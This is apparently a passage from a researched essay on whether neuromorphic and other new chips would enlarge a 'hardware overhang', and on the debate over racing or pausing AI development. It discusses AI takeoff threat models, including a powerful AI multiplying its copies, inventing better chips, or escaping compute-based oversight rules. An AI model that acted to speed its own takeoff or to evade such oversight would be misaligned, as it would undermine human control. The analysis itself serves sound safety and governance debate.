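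*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test on a larger system, with an 8-billion-parameter model spread over 84 cards in six servers. The system generated about 10,000 tokens per second in total for 28 users, and each user waited 2.8 milliseconds per token. The servers drew 10 kilowatts, or about one joule per token. The cards used less than half of that, and ordinary processors, fans and other equipment used the rest. Counting only the cards, as the 2024 comparison did, therefore leaves out much of the energy.

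DeBole and colleagues didn't run the model on graphics processors, but devrandom's figure of 2,000 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model on one H100 allows a crude comparison. OpenAI's data centres draw 1.1 kilowatts for each H100. At that power, the H100 would use 0.55 joules per token for a model almost nine times as large. The conditions were different, and an H100 reaches such a rate only when it serves many users. Still, the comparison suggests that NorthPole's clearest advantage is its speed for each user, and that it saves much less energy once a graphics processor is busy.

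NorthPole also has little room for long texts. Each of the 28 users was limited to 2,048 tokens, including the prompt, and doubling that limit halved the number of users to 14. A full rack holds three copies of the 8-billion-parameter model and would draw about 30 kilowatts, a figure extrapolated from the six servers. DeBole and colleagues worked out how to fit OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 120 billion parameters, on 440 cards in two racks, but they give no results from running it.

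### Spiking models on ordinary chips

In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Chou and colleagues (2025) converted existing language models into models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. These models use a form of spiking code but run on conventional hardware. The researchers trained them on processors from MetaX, a Chinese maker of graphics chips.

According to *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), a report on the successor models, the original 7-billion-parameter model produced the first token of its response to 4-million-token inputs more than 100 times faster. The gain didn't require a neuromorphic chip. The model's computation on long texts grows in proportion to their length, whereas a standard Transformer's grows with the square of the length.

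The report also gives a theoretical energy saving of more than 40-fold, but this covers only the arithmetic and is relative to 16-bit multiply-adds. When a model generates text for one user, fetching the parameters from memory can take 1,000 times as much energy as the arithmetic. In that case, even eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would save very little, unless the chip also stored the parameters close to its processing units.

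### Training, software and manufacturing

*Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 review in *Nature* by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, sets out what the field would need to build large, practical systems. They write that such systems still face important challenges "at every level of the stack", from the devices to the programs that run on them.

Training is one of them. Backpropagation has difficulty working out how much each connection in a spiking network contributed to an error, because a small change in V usually has no effect on a neuron's output, and at the threshold the output jumps from 0 to 1. Researchers often get around this by treating the output as if it changed smoothly during training, a method called surrogate gradients. This requires storing what every neuron did at every time step, which takes a lot of memory. Another approach is to train an ordinary network and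 convert it to a spiking one, as the SpikingBrain team did. A third is to strengthen or weaken each connection according to when the two neurons it joins spike. This needs no central calculation, but it has not produced anything comparable to today's language models.

Programmers must also do by hand much of the work that existing software handles on a graphics processor. Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for Loihi 2's neurons and replace two standard functions with approximations. Even adding up the squares of a layer's outputs required special neurons to collect the numbers. Intel offers the software they used only to members of its research community. Predicting how fast a program will run is also a research problem, the subject of *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026).

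Low precision is less of an obstacle, at least for models of this size. In simulations on a graphics processor, Abreu and colleagues found no loss of accuracy with 8-bit parameters and 16-bit signals, although 8-bit signals reduced it by up to 11 per cent. IBM's 8-billion-parameter model also matched the original's accuracy on NorthPole, but DeBole and colleagues had to retrain it for up to two weeks on eight H100 graphics processors to achieve this.

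Few neuromorphic chips exist. Hala Point, Darwin Monkey and the NorthPole rack together contain 2,400, while the stock of ordinary AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 20 million H100s. On-chip memory is also expensive to make. According to 大原 (2026), in *半導体プロセスの新たな覇権！ インテルのDNNプロセッサーはAMDやMetaを凌駕する配線密度と演算密度*, memory circuits no longer shrink much as manufacturing improves, so making them with a costly, up-to-date process is wasteful. Intel's engineers have tried making the memory and processor separately and stacking them in a research chip for conventional neural networks.

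That chip illustrates another difficulty for neuromorphic designs, which is that their competitors can adopt the same ideas. Nvidia is also exploring ways to stack memory and processors. In 2026 Intel presented a conventional AI circuit that calculates inside its memory and performs 147 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, almost ten times the efficiency Intel claims for Hala Point. A small research circuit should be more efficient than a complete machine, but this one shows that engineers can combine memory and computation without using spikes.

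### Products and funding in 2026

None of the large machines is a commercial substitute for a graphics processor. Loihi 2 is a research chip, although Ericsson has tested it as a way to make its telecoms equipment more efficient. IBM offered access to its NorthPole system through its own cloud software in late 2025 but still called it a research prototype. UTSA (2025), the university of the *Nature* review's lead author, reports that the reviewers expect a range of neuromorphic systems for different uses rather than one design for all of them.

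Investors have begun to put large sums into related ideas. Unconventional AI, founded in San Francisco in September 2025, raised $475 million that December at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Its chief executive, Naveen Rao, has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and has sold two earlier AI companies. He wants to use the physical behaviour of silicon circuits to do the work that a digital chip does with explicit arithmetic, according to *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 ‘언컨벤셔널 AI’* (최, 2026). The company aims to reduce the energy used by AI a thousandfold. The $475 million it raised equals a little over four hours of the world's current spending on AI chips and data centres, which is almost $1 trillion a year.

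Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has a similar goal but a longer timetable. Peddie (2026), in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, reports that Tan wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years developing a new kind of processor modelled on the brain, possibly a neuromorphic one, which would be ready between 2036 and 2041.

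## Whether neuromorphic chips would enlarge or shrink an overhang

Even if a chip like the one Tan wants reaches the market around 2040, it may make little difference to the first human-level AI. Its effect depends on whether the AI can run on ordinary chips and whether people have by then bought neuromorphic chips for some other reason.

### Extra capacity for AI that runs on ordinary chips

Suppose the world has 10 million graphics chips, and a new neuromorphic chip can do the work of 100 of them when it runs advanced AI. If factories make 10,000 of the new chips in the first year, they add the equivalent of a million graphics chips, or 10 per cent. In general, the first year adds

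v × m / G

as a share of existing capacity, where G is the number of graphics chips, m the number of new chips and v the number of graphics chips that each new one is worth. The table keeps G at 10 million.

| New chips made in the first year | Each worth 10 graphics chips | Each worth 100 | Each worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

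A value of 100 is generous, since one NorthPole card in IBM's tests generated about half as many tokens per second as an H100 serving 16 users. If each new chip were worth half a graphics chip, 10,000 of them would add 0.05 per cent.

Meanwhile, the stock of graphics chips would keep growing. If that stock and the yearly output of neuromorphic chips both doubled every year, neuromorphic capacity would equal 5 per cent of graphics-chip capacity after one year and 7.5 per cent after two, and would never exceed 10 per cent. If neuromorphic output grew tenfold each year instead, neuromorphic capacity would overtake graphics-chip capacity in the third year. Governments and rival companies could observe even this very fast expansion while it was under way.

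Low-power chips could make more difference where electricity is scarce. At OpenAI's 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a 110-megawatt site can support about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Chips that did the same work with a tenth of the power would raise the limit to a million, though the site's owner would still have to buy and install the new chips.

### AI that needs neuromorphic chips

If advanced AI could run only on neuromorphic chips, and each copy needed 100 chips of one design, Hala Point, Darwin Monkey and the NorthPole rack could together run 22 copies. Muehlhauser and Salamon similarly argued in 2012 that if AI turned out to need quantum computers, there would be few for it to run on.

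An AI built for digital neuromorphic chips could also run on ordinary computers, which can simulate those chips, though less efficiently. If each new chip did the work of 100 graphics chips, the 10 million existing graphics chips would match 100,000 new ones, or ten times the first year's output. Most copies of the AI would then run on the old hardware. The first 10,000 new chips would provide more capacity than the graphics chips only if each did the work of more than 1,000 of them.

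If the advantage were that large, chip production would at first limit the speed of takeoff. Manufacturers could probably switch to a digital design sooner than to one that relied on memristors or other unfamiliar components.

### Chips bought for other purposes

Neuromorphic chips could create a large overhang if they became common before anyone had the software for advanced AI, the way graphics cards spread through video games. Rager and Webster suggest in an Effective Altruism Forum post that the move from central computing clusters to AI on small devices encourages investment in neuromorphic hardware. Many phones, cameras and cars might then already contain chips that could run a later algorithm.

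Most of those chips would be hard to use together. Suppose a billion phones each contain a neuromorphic circuit with a hundredth of a graphics chip's computing power. Together they would match the 10 million graphics chips, but a copy of an AI that needs one whole graphics chip would have to run across 100 phones and pass data between them over a mobile network for every token. Even Byrnes's brain-like AGI, which he thinks could run on a gaming card, would be too big for one such phone.

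Neuromorphic chips in data centres would be much easier to divert, because a few companies would own them and fast links would already connect them. The chips would also have to be flexible enough to run the new algorithm. Graphics cards were useful for AI because they multiply grids of numbers for any purpose, whereas a chip designed to detect movement in a camera image might not be able to do anything else.

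### Mortal computation

These examples have assumed that a developer with one working copy can install it on every suitable machine, which may not be possible on some analogue hardware. Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing to run exactly the same model on different machines. An analogue device could use much less power if it learned to exploit the quirks of its own components, but what it learned would be of little use to a device with different quirks. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware.

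A memristor that should store a connection strength of 0.50 might settle at 0.53. Training on that chip would adjust other connections to compensate. On a second chip, the same programming signal might produce 0.46, and the adjustments that helped the first chip would make the error worse. With billions of connections, such errors can add up.

Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, conclude that developers must train a model, or at least fine-tune it, on each analogue system that will run it. The stored values may also drift during use, which would require periodic retraining. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes this as a trade-off in which developers give up the ability to copy a program to millions of machines but may save a great deal of energy.

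Mortal computation rules out an immediate jump from one copy to many, but the delay could be short. How much it would slow a takeoff depends on how long each device takes to learn. If the original training took 90 days and every further device needed 1 per cent as long, a new copy would be ready in less than a day. Hinton describes a slower method, in which a new device learns to imitate the outputs of an old one. If a lesson takes a month and each device can teach only one other at a time, the number of copies doubles every month, reaching 1,024 after ten months. But a developer might be able to record the first device's outputs and use them to teach any number of devices at once, in which case a million copies could be ready after a month.

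It would also make the copies less useful to one another. Digital copies can pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their parameters, but analogue devices can't if the same parameter value has a different effect in each one. Hinton thinks this kind of sharing explains how chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Analogue chips would also be hard to divert from one AI to another. According to Ulmann and colleagues, rewriting the values in resistive memory takes a lot of energy and gradually wears out the devices. The divertible share, f, would therefore probably be lower than for graphics processors.

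Training on the device may become easier. In a method called equilibrium propagation, the circuit first settles freely on an answer, then settles again while a weak signal nudges its output towards the correct one. The change in voltage across each component between the two states determines how to adjust that component. Ulmann and colleagues write that the method works despite imperfect components. It would let each device learn more efficiently, but what a device learned would still suit only that device.

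Mortal computation affects memristor grids and other hardware that computes with imprecise physical quantities, including, to some extent, the analogue circuits in BrainScaleS. It doesn't affect digital designs such as Loihi 2, NorthPole and Darwin 3, so the number of chips limits how many copies today's largest neuromorphic machines can run.

### Cannell's argument from the brain's efficiency

Better chips could also speed up a takeoff already under way, if human-level AIs designed hardware far more efficient than ours. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that there is little room for such gains. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, chips that matched it could keep improving for perhaps two more decades at the usual pace, and AI might make those improvements much faster. If the brain is already close to the limit, engineers will have made most of the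 possible improvements by the time their chips match it, so takeoff would be slower.

Cannell's estimate starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum heat that a computer must release when it erases a bit of information. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell argues that a conventional computer needs nearer 1 electronvolt to keep errors rare, plus about 1 more for every nanometre of wire the bit travels. At that rate the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt, and he adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the calculations at its synapses. He puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, so he concludes that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the limit for a computer of its size. He estimates that the graphics processors of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limits.

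Fetching parameters from separate memory puts graphics processors at a further disadvantage. Cannell calculates that reading 10^15 bits, enough for a model the size of a brain, across 3 centimetres of wire takes almost 3 kilojoules. Doing so 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids most of this energy use because it sends only the neurons' signals over long distances. Cannell therefore expects AI hardware to become more like the brain. He thinks that with better software as well, a brain-scale AI could eventually run on about 10 watts, which would allow up to a trillion of them on the world's near-future power supply.

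These figures are compatible with a large overhang on ordinary chips. Cannell estimates that one 2021 graphics processor was fast enough to run a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 processors could hold the network and run 1,000 copies of it, which would share parameters. At one processor per copy, the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could run 16 million copies. If Cannell is right about physics, better chips would not quickly add much to that number, but developers could still go from one copy to millions without them.

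### Does efficiency matter?

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's physics, arguing that a computer could in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit instead of releasing it all as heat, and that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. Cannell's estimate of about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit multiplication assumes an analogue calculation, whereas the theoretical minimum for a digital one is below 0.32 electronvolts.

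In the comments, Cannell replies that he meant only conventional computers, which cannot recover this energy, and agrees that he should have said so more consistently. Hardly anyone is working on reversible computing, which would recover it, and nobody knows whether it would be practical. If limited to conventional computers, his argument is reasonable for the first months after human-level AI arrives, but weaker for later years, when AIs might have invented new kinds of hardware.

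Other critics doubt that efficiency matters much. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compares brains with birds, which fly a long way on few calories. Aeroplanes burn far more energy, but fuel is cheap and they cross the Atlantic much faster. Brains evolved when food was scarce, and a body can't add a second one, but an AI developer can buy more electricity or add another graphics processor.

Cannell's own prices support this reply. He estimates that electricity and cooling for one brain-scale AI would cost about $2,000 a year, compared with about $20,000 to rent data-centre processors for it. He accepts that energy costs probably wouldn't hold back early human-level AI. Instead, he expects the price of graphics processors to soar until factories can make more. Energy would matter once there were very many copies. At his figure of 1 kilowatt each, a billion AIs would draw a terawatt, while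 all AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts. Neuromorphic chips might then be the cheapest way to run more AIs.

Byrnes replied to Cannell that a takeoff lasting days or months wouldn't depend on better chips, because new chips take too long to make. Progress that fast would have to come from better code, more training or more of the existing hardware. Cannell agrees that the main thing missing is knowledge of the right algorithm.

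A commenter on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* suggested making more graphics processors. Cannell replied in 2023 that even a tenfold increase would take time, because Nvidia wasn't yet making a million high-end ones a year. It did take time, but not much. In 2025 alone, manufacturers sold chips equivalent to about 13 million H100s.

### Self-assembled hardware

Rager and Webster are concerned about an unusual kind of neuromorphic hardware that might one day be easy to make. To make it, a researcher puts a drop of liquid containing tiny wires onto an insulating surface, where the wires form a tangled network. Electrical signals change how well the junctions between wires conduct, which gives the network a form of memory. Every network is different, and making them may not require a chip factory's clean rooms and precise equipment.

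If companies sold benchtop kits for making such networks, first researchers and then hobbyists could experiment with them. Rager and Webster fear that governments would find it harder to monitor AI development, much as they struggle to control 3D-printed weapons, and that more people would join a race towards advanced AI. They also worry that nobody would understand how the networks reached their decisions. They knew of no research on interpreting AI at the hardware level, and they recommend paying some of the engineers who develop neuromorphic devices to work on safety.

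The technology is a long way from posing these dangers. Rager and Webster report that nanowire networks can do simple image classification, but that their memory is mostly short-term and no training method yet relies only on changes within the network. Rager and Webster expect a separate digital computer to do the training. Anyone training an advanced AI this way would therefore still need digital hardware, which governments could monitor. Mortal computation would be another obstacle, because a hobbyist couldn't simply download a powerful model and install it on a home-made network whose wires were arranged differently.

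### Rules written in FLOP

Some laws use training compute to determine which AI models need extra oversight. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the European Union's AI Act and a former US executive order as examples. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) warns that such rules could miss powerful neuromorphic systems entirely, because spiking chips don't perform the operations that the rules count.

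The same is true of an analogue grid. A regulator could convert the work of either into FLOP, but there is no agreed rate. Rager and Webster estimate that one operation at an artificial synapse is equivalent to about 10 FLOP, based on a comparison of two networks that recognise handwritten digits. They note that other tasks could give a different figure. Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a spiking model's training takes 2 × 10^24 synaptic operations. The rule covers the model if each operation counts as 10 FLOP, but not if it counts as 1.

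*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* favours measuring the energy and time a system takes per token. Both are easy to check on any chip, but they measure efficiency, so a small, harmless model on a good chip would score better than a dangerous one on a data centre full of old processors. These measurements would help a regulator notice that a new kind of hardware had made AI cheaper to run, but they couldn't replace a measure of how much training a model had received.

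For now the gap is mostly theoretical. The SpikingBrain team and IBM both trained on conventional processors, so a regulator could count the operations in the usual way. The rules would start to miss models if developers did large training runs on neuromorphic chips. The EU could respond fairly quickly because the European Commission can change the FLOP threshold and add other benchmarks without Parliament's full approval, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. But a better way of counting operations wouldn't catch the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, because its training would use about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, far below a threshold of 10^25 on any chip.

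## Whether to speed up or pause AI because of an overhang

A rule that stops large training runs leaves chip factories free to keep working. Some people therefore think that slowing AI down could make it more dangerous, because hardware would pile up in the meantime. Their argument has five steps:

1. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful whatever AI laboratories do.
2. The longer human-level AI takes to arrive, the more spare hardware will be waiting for it.
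3. More spare hardware makes takeoff faster.
4. A slower takeoff is safer.
5. Developers should therefore build human-level AI soon.

This turns Shulman and Sandberg's forecast, that a late arrival would be an abrupt one, into advice.

### Altman's case for an early AGI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He considered four combinations, with AGI arriving soon or late and takeoff being slow or fast, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought an early AGI with a slow takeoff was the safest. It seemed to him that an early arrival would make coordination easier and favour "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". Readers on LessWrong debated that sentence in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*.

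Altman also suggested that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast their training compute grows, and that they would probably have to slow down together at critical moments.

Supporters of his position add that only a handful of companies, most of them Western, can currently build the most advanced AI, and that their data centres are too big to hide, so an agreement among these companies should be easier now than later. They also think a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, because researchers could experiment on very capable systems and governments tend to act only once they can see what they are dealing with.

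Suppose takeoff would begin in 2040 and last one year if nobody hurried to build AI, but would begin in 2030 and last three years if AI were built early. Building early would then mean ten fewer years of preparation and two more years of takeoff, so it would be safer only if a year of takeoff were worth more than five years of preparation.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose describes the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as an accidental pause for alignment research, the effort to make AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked mostly on theory. She thinks this work did little good and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas.

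One LessWrong reader found Altman's claim about overhang puzzling because companies in 2023 still had a lot of room to enlarge their training runs, so an AGI that arrived very soon would leave most of the world's chips unused. Davidson's estimates from the same year support this. Another reader replied that Altman probably meant that if everyone stopped work on AGI for ten years, hardware might improve so much that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

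The first reader then distinguished between researchers needing ten years of steady work to build AGI and researchers stopping for ten years, then building it almost at once. If they needed the ten years, AGI was hard to build and may take most of the available hardware, whereas a pause lets the hardware grow while the problem stays the same. Altman's argument therefore applies much better to a deliberate pause than to long timelines in general. In Davidson's simulations, an AGI that is easier to build arrives sooner and has a shorter takeoff, so an early arrival doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff.

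### MIRI's reply

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose best-known members want a worldwide ban on more advanced AI, answered the argument in 2025. Its response, *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, is a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

MIRI expects intelligence to have threshold effects, in which a gradual improvement suddenly has much larger consequences. The change from chimpanzees to people was gradual, but it was too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, the first powerful AI might need a large share of the world's computing power to run, but still be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips. A thousand faster AIs could soon follow. MIRI thinks there is plenty of room to improve efficiency, because a data centre uses as much electricity as a small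 city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb.

In the formula N = fH/r, this is a fall in r, the computing power each copy needs. Using up all the hardware keeps N small only when the AI first arrives. If r then fell a thousandfold, N would grow as much as if the world's stock of chips had doubled every year for ten years. The objection is stronger the faster this happens. At the recent rate for language models it would take about three years, which is not obviously a fast takeoff, but AIs doing the research might achieve it much faster.

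MIRI's other point about hardware doesn't depend on that assumption. When a training run ends, its chips become free, so training on every available chip doesn't use up the overhang and may create one. This is a serious problem for the case for speeding up, because every leading model today takes far more hardware to train than to run.

MIRI also denies that building AIs sooner helps to make them safe. It cites older writing by Soares, who argued that alignment requires serial effort, in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose the problem needs ten such steps, each taking a year. Bringing takeoff forward from 2040 to 2030 would remove enough time for all ten, and making takeoff two years longer would restore enough time for only two, unless AI sped up the work. Belrose would answer that researchers can't make the right discoveries without capable models to test them on. MIRI and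 Belrose disagree mainly about whether lessons from weaker AI will still hold for much stronger AI, and the amount of spare hardware doesn't affect the answer.

### Altman's chips

After publishing his essay, Altman tried to raise money to manufacture AI chips. *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions undercut OpenAI’s safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that someone worried about too much hardware should not try to make more of it. Its author later commented that the post had aged well, because OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. MIRI considers the deals proof that Altman's overhang argument was only an excuse.

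One defence is that developers would use these chips for AI immediately, so they would learn from each increase in scale and no idle stock would build up. But chips already in use also count towards an overhang if their owners can divert them, and the easiest to divert are chips designed for AI in data centres that AI companies control.

Another defence, from a reader of the post, is that a fast takeoff by definition comes later than a slow one, so anything that brings AI forward also makes takeoff slower. That would be true if the end date of takeoff were fixed, but extra chips can bring the end forward by more than the beginning. If OpenAI's orders doubled the world's stock of chips, which would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, AGI would have to arrive about nine months earlier for the stock at its arrival to be the same as it would have been without the orders.

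*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* divides an overhang into unused investment, unused hardware efficiency and unused software efficiency. If AGI is near, more investment can greatly raise the model's maximum takeoff speed, partly because developers can run more AI researchers when takeoff begins. Pausing improvements in software efficiency can have the same effect. The model therefore gives a reason against both Altman's spending and some kinds of pause.

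Altman's argument could still be right, but his spending suggests that he may not have been acting on it. As another sign of this, a reader in the LessWrong discussion pointed to OpenAI's statement that it postponed GPT-4's release partly to avoid speeding up the race, which makes little sense for a company that thinks an early AGI is safer.

### Belrose's case against a pause

The overhang argument is also an objection to pausing AI. Belrose notes that most proposals, including the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter and those of the campaign group PauseAI, would stop the development of larger models but not of better chips. Hardware research would be much harder to stop, because graphics processors have many other uses.

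Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys in graphics processors doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. If governments then ended the pause all at once, developers could use all of that extra computing power immediately. Existing models would also become more capable during the pause, since cheaper hardware would let them generate and compare more ideas before answering.

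Belrose has other objections to a pause, including that research would move to countries with looser rules. But she thinks nearly all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, so the overhang matters a great deal to her conclusion. In a slow takeoff, developers can use well-tested AIs to check slightly stronger ones, but after a jump, the new AI may be far more capable than anything available to check it.

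### A two-year pause in numbers

Suppose the stock of usable chips doubles every year, and the largest training run normally grows at the same rate. Suppose also that a government freezes the size of the largest run for two years. The table shows the largest permitted run, with its initial size set to 1, if the government then removes the limit or raises it gradually.

| Years since the pause began | No pause | Limit removed after two years | Limit then doubles every six months | Limit then doubles every year |
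|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Removing the limit allows the largest training run to grow fourfold at once, but it is never bigger than it would have been without a pause. Any harm from the pause would come from squeezing two years of growth into one step.

Whether a pause also gains time depends on how large a training run must be to produce dangerous AI. If the dangerous size is 3, developers would reach it after about 19 months without a pause and after 24 months with one. If it is 8, they would reach it after three years either way, so a pause that ends abruptly would gain no time.

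If the limit doubles every six months, the largest run returns to its old trend after two years, and no single step is more than twofold. Belrose's complaint about gradual endings still applies, because growth during those two years is twice as fast as usual on a logarithmic scale. A limit that doubles once a year avoids this faster growth and makes the delay permanent. But the law then always permits only a quarter of what the hardware could do, so a fourfold jump remains possible if someone breaks the rule or a government repeals it.

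The table assumes that a developer can use four times as many chips as soon as it is allowed to. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, calls this the catch-up model and contrasts it with one in which progress resumes at its old rate. He thinks the actual outcome would be somewhere between the two. A training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the same team had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, and a laboratory that has been making progress also has more revenue, better AI tools and more staff.

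*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong post written in 2023, considers how quickly developers would have to use up the overhang after a pause for researchers to lose valuable time. Suppose the last stretch before superintelligence would take two years without a pause. If developers pause for two years and the last stretch then takes one year, researchers have three years in all, but only one with rapidly improving models. If the last stretch still takes two years, they have lost nothing. The author doubts that developers could use up a large overhang in a few months, because they would also need new infrastructure, new algorithms and more people, and some of that work has to happen in sequence.

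One reader of the post expected a much larger jump. The RTX 4090 graphics card runs AI models about four times as fast as its predecessor, so three more such generations during a three-year pause would bring a 64-fold gain. The reader assumed that better algorithms would contribute at least as much, and that companies would double the budget for their largest run every year. Multiplying the three gains gives a factor of about 32,000.

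That is too high, partly because the next card came out more than two years after the 4090. If chips become 30 per cent more cost-effective and algorithms three times as efficient each year, the same calculation gives 2.2 × 27 × 8, or about 475. The 8 is for growing budgets, but according to the post, companies probably wouldn't keep raising budgets for training runs they weren't allowed to do. Without budget growth, the factor is about 59. A 59-fold increase would still be a large step to take at once, though without a pause developers would have made the same increase over three years.

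### Would chip production keep growing?

If a pause reduced demand for chips, factories would make fewer of them. In the example, manufacturers made half of the existing stock in the year before the pause. If they kept making chips at that rate instead of doubling their output every year, the stock would take two years to double. If they halved their output, the stock would grow by 50 per cent in those two years.

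Readers of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argued that demand for chips would stay strong even if the largest customers cut back, because Nvidia also sells graphics cards to gamers and people would go on using existing AI models. They also took the chip shortage of 2023 as a sign that factory capacity, rather than demand, was limiting supply. The author instead concluded from the shortage that if manufacturers were reluctant to expand during a boom, they would be more reluctant after their largest customers cut back.

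The point about games has become much weaker since then because spending on AI chips has grown so much. The point about existing models is stronger, since developers also use many of their chips to serve customers, which a ban on large training runs would still allow. But investors are paying for new data centres partly because they expect better models. If they thought a pause would last, orders could fall well before any chips sat idle.

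Governments could also limit chip production directly. One reader of the post preferred this to a ban on training runs, because an industry can't quickly make up for a large factory that opens five years late. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that advanced AI depends on a great deal of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives considerable leverage to anyone who wants to restrain AI. Belrose is right that other industries would object, but a limit on the most advanced AI chips would affect fewer of them than a limit on all graphics processors.

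### How pauses end

A sudden jump also requires the restriction to end suddenly. Jeffrey Heninger, whose study for AI Impacts found no clear historical example of an overhang, thinks this is unlikely because regulations are easier to pass than to repeal. The coalition that won a temporary ban will still exist when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it will probably have less money. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. Some have since been relaxed, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974.

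Heninger also considers two cases in which an overhang might have formed. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while American industry became more productive and other countries kept producing it. Consumption estimates show that Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though Heninger couldn't find good price data. Nuclear power was becoming cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter regulation made reactors much more expensive to build. Its supporters hope that looser rules would cut construction costs tenfold. The overhang argument implies that the old trend continued unseen, in which case looser rules would cut costs about a millionfold.

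Nuclear power is a poor match for AI because nothing like faster chips was accumulating while reactors became more expensive. A reader of the study instead suggested the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of the major powers' warships. The United States got better performance from ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left the treaty. A limit on training runs might lead to similar behaviour.

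Stein-Perlman writes that a limit on training compute could end abruptly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it after a rival country made an alarming advance. He recommends deciding in advance what will replace the limit, such as a gradually rising ceiling or safety tests for large training runs. A critic of Belrose's essay accepts that stopping temporarily and then removing every limit would make a fast takeoff more likely, but disputes that a pause has to end that way.

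### Compute caps and better algorithms

Even with the same chips, developers could do more after a pause if researchers had found better algorithms in the meantime. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much computing power such discoveries take. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations in pretraining (the main stage of training, on huge amounts of text) that developers used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and estimated the speed of the hardware.

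Many of the experiments were small. Those that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics processors. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s could repeat them in half a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to test. Most of these were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a model, although some needed many chips at once.

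Barnett considers limiting how many operations each researcher or company can use, for example to 10^21 FLOP a month, or how many chips each can own. Either a cap at the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or a cap of eight H100 chips would still have allowed about half of the innovations. He concludes that such caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US restrictions on chip exports are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

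However, the computing requirements for innovations are rising. Excluding innovations that took almost no computation, the number of operations required has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the required hardware speed about 2.1-fold, while the price-performance of chips improves only 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow progress noticeably, and it would still be 10 to 100 times lower than the computation used to train the leading models of 2025.

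Barnett counts only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale, though researchers with less computing power would probably waste less of it. He also gives every innovation the same weight. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the measured progress in language models to the Transformer, which would have fit easily under either cap. But its advantage grows with scale, so researchers might not have discovered its full value until the cap ended.

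The next table combines hardware and software progress over a two-year pause. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year, or nine over two years. The middle column is based on the assumption that losing half the innovations halves this progress on a logarithmic scale, which leaves a threefold gain.

| Chip production during the pause | No better algorithms | Half the usual progress | All the usual progress |
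|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every year | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| Stays at the previous year's level | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Stops | 1 | 3 | 9 |

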